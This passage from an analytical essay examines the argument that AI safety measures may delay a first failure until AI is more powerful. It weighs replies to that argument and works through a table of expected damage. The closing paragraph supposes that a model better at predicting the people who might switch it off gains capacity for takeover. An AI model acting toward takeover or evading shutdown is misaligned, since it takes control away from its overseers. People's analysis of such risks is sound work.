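3. Safety measures raise the level of power we should expect AI to have reached by then.
4. We should not do something if we expect it to make things worse.

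Cappelen and colleagues don't discuss hallucination in particular, but their argument could also apply to greater accuracy. As a model makes fewer mistakes, people give it more access and check it less, so its first serious failure may come when it controls more.

Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply. *Optimists* reject the first premise because they expect safety to improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety measures rely on fallible people and devices, that each step closer to perfection is harder than the last, and that even if safety and danger were evenly matched, chance fluctuations would eventually allow a disaster.

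*Mitigators* reject the second premise, arguing that a net under the climber can keep a higher fall from being a worse one. Cappelen and colleagues reply that damage is harder to undo than to cause, and that such measures may also delay the first failure. But they concede that some measures work well both to prevent failure and to limit its damage, just as handles on the rock make a fall less likely and give the climber something to grab on the way down.

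*Holists* say that the first failure isn't the only thing that matters. For instance, people might learn from it, or the benefits of AI might outweigh it. The authors doubt people would learn quickly enough, and think weighing the long-run benefits is a gamble.

The first premise is the weakest, because it gives the climber no way to reach the top. Suppose that a failure this year would do 1 unit of damage, that the figure doubles every year, and that the first failure ends the project. The expected damage depends on whether the danger ever ends:

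| Chance of failure each year | Danger grows for ever | Danger ends after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 60% | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 10% | No upper limit | 0.6 |

In the middle column, the argument is right, and every reduction in the chance of failure makes things worse. In the last column, a modest reduction makes things slightly worse, but a large one halves the expected damage. The danger might end if, for example, researchers found a dependable way to check what a model is trying to do, but nobody knows whether they will. A modest reduction makes things worse in both columns, which is some support for the worry behind the argument even if its first premise is false.

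Accuracy, when used as a safety measure, also covers several different abilities. A model that says "I don't know" instead of inventing a court ruling is less likely to cause an accident, and it can do this without knowing anything about the people who might switch it off. A model that predicts those people better has more of what a takeover requires. Developers could in principle make a model better at admitting ignorance without making it better at predicting people. At present, though, they mostly train one general model for many uses, and customers will pay for an agent that can anticipate what a colleague, a supplier or a competitor will do next.
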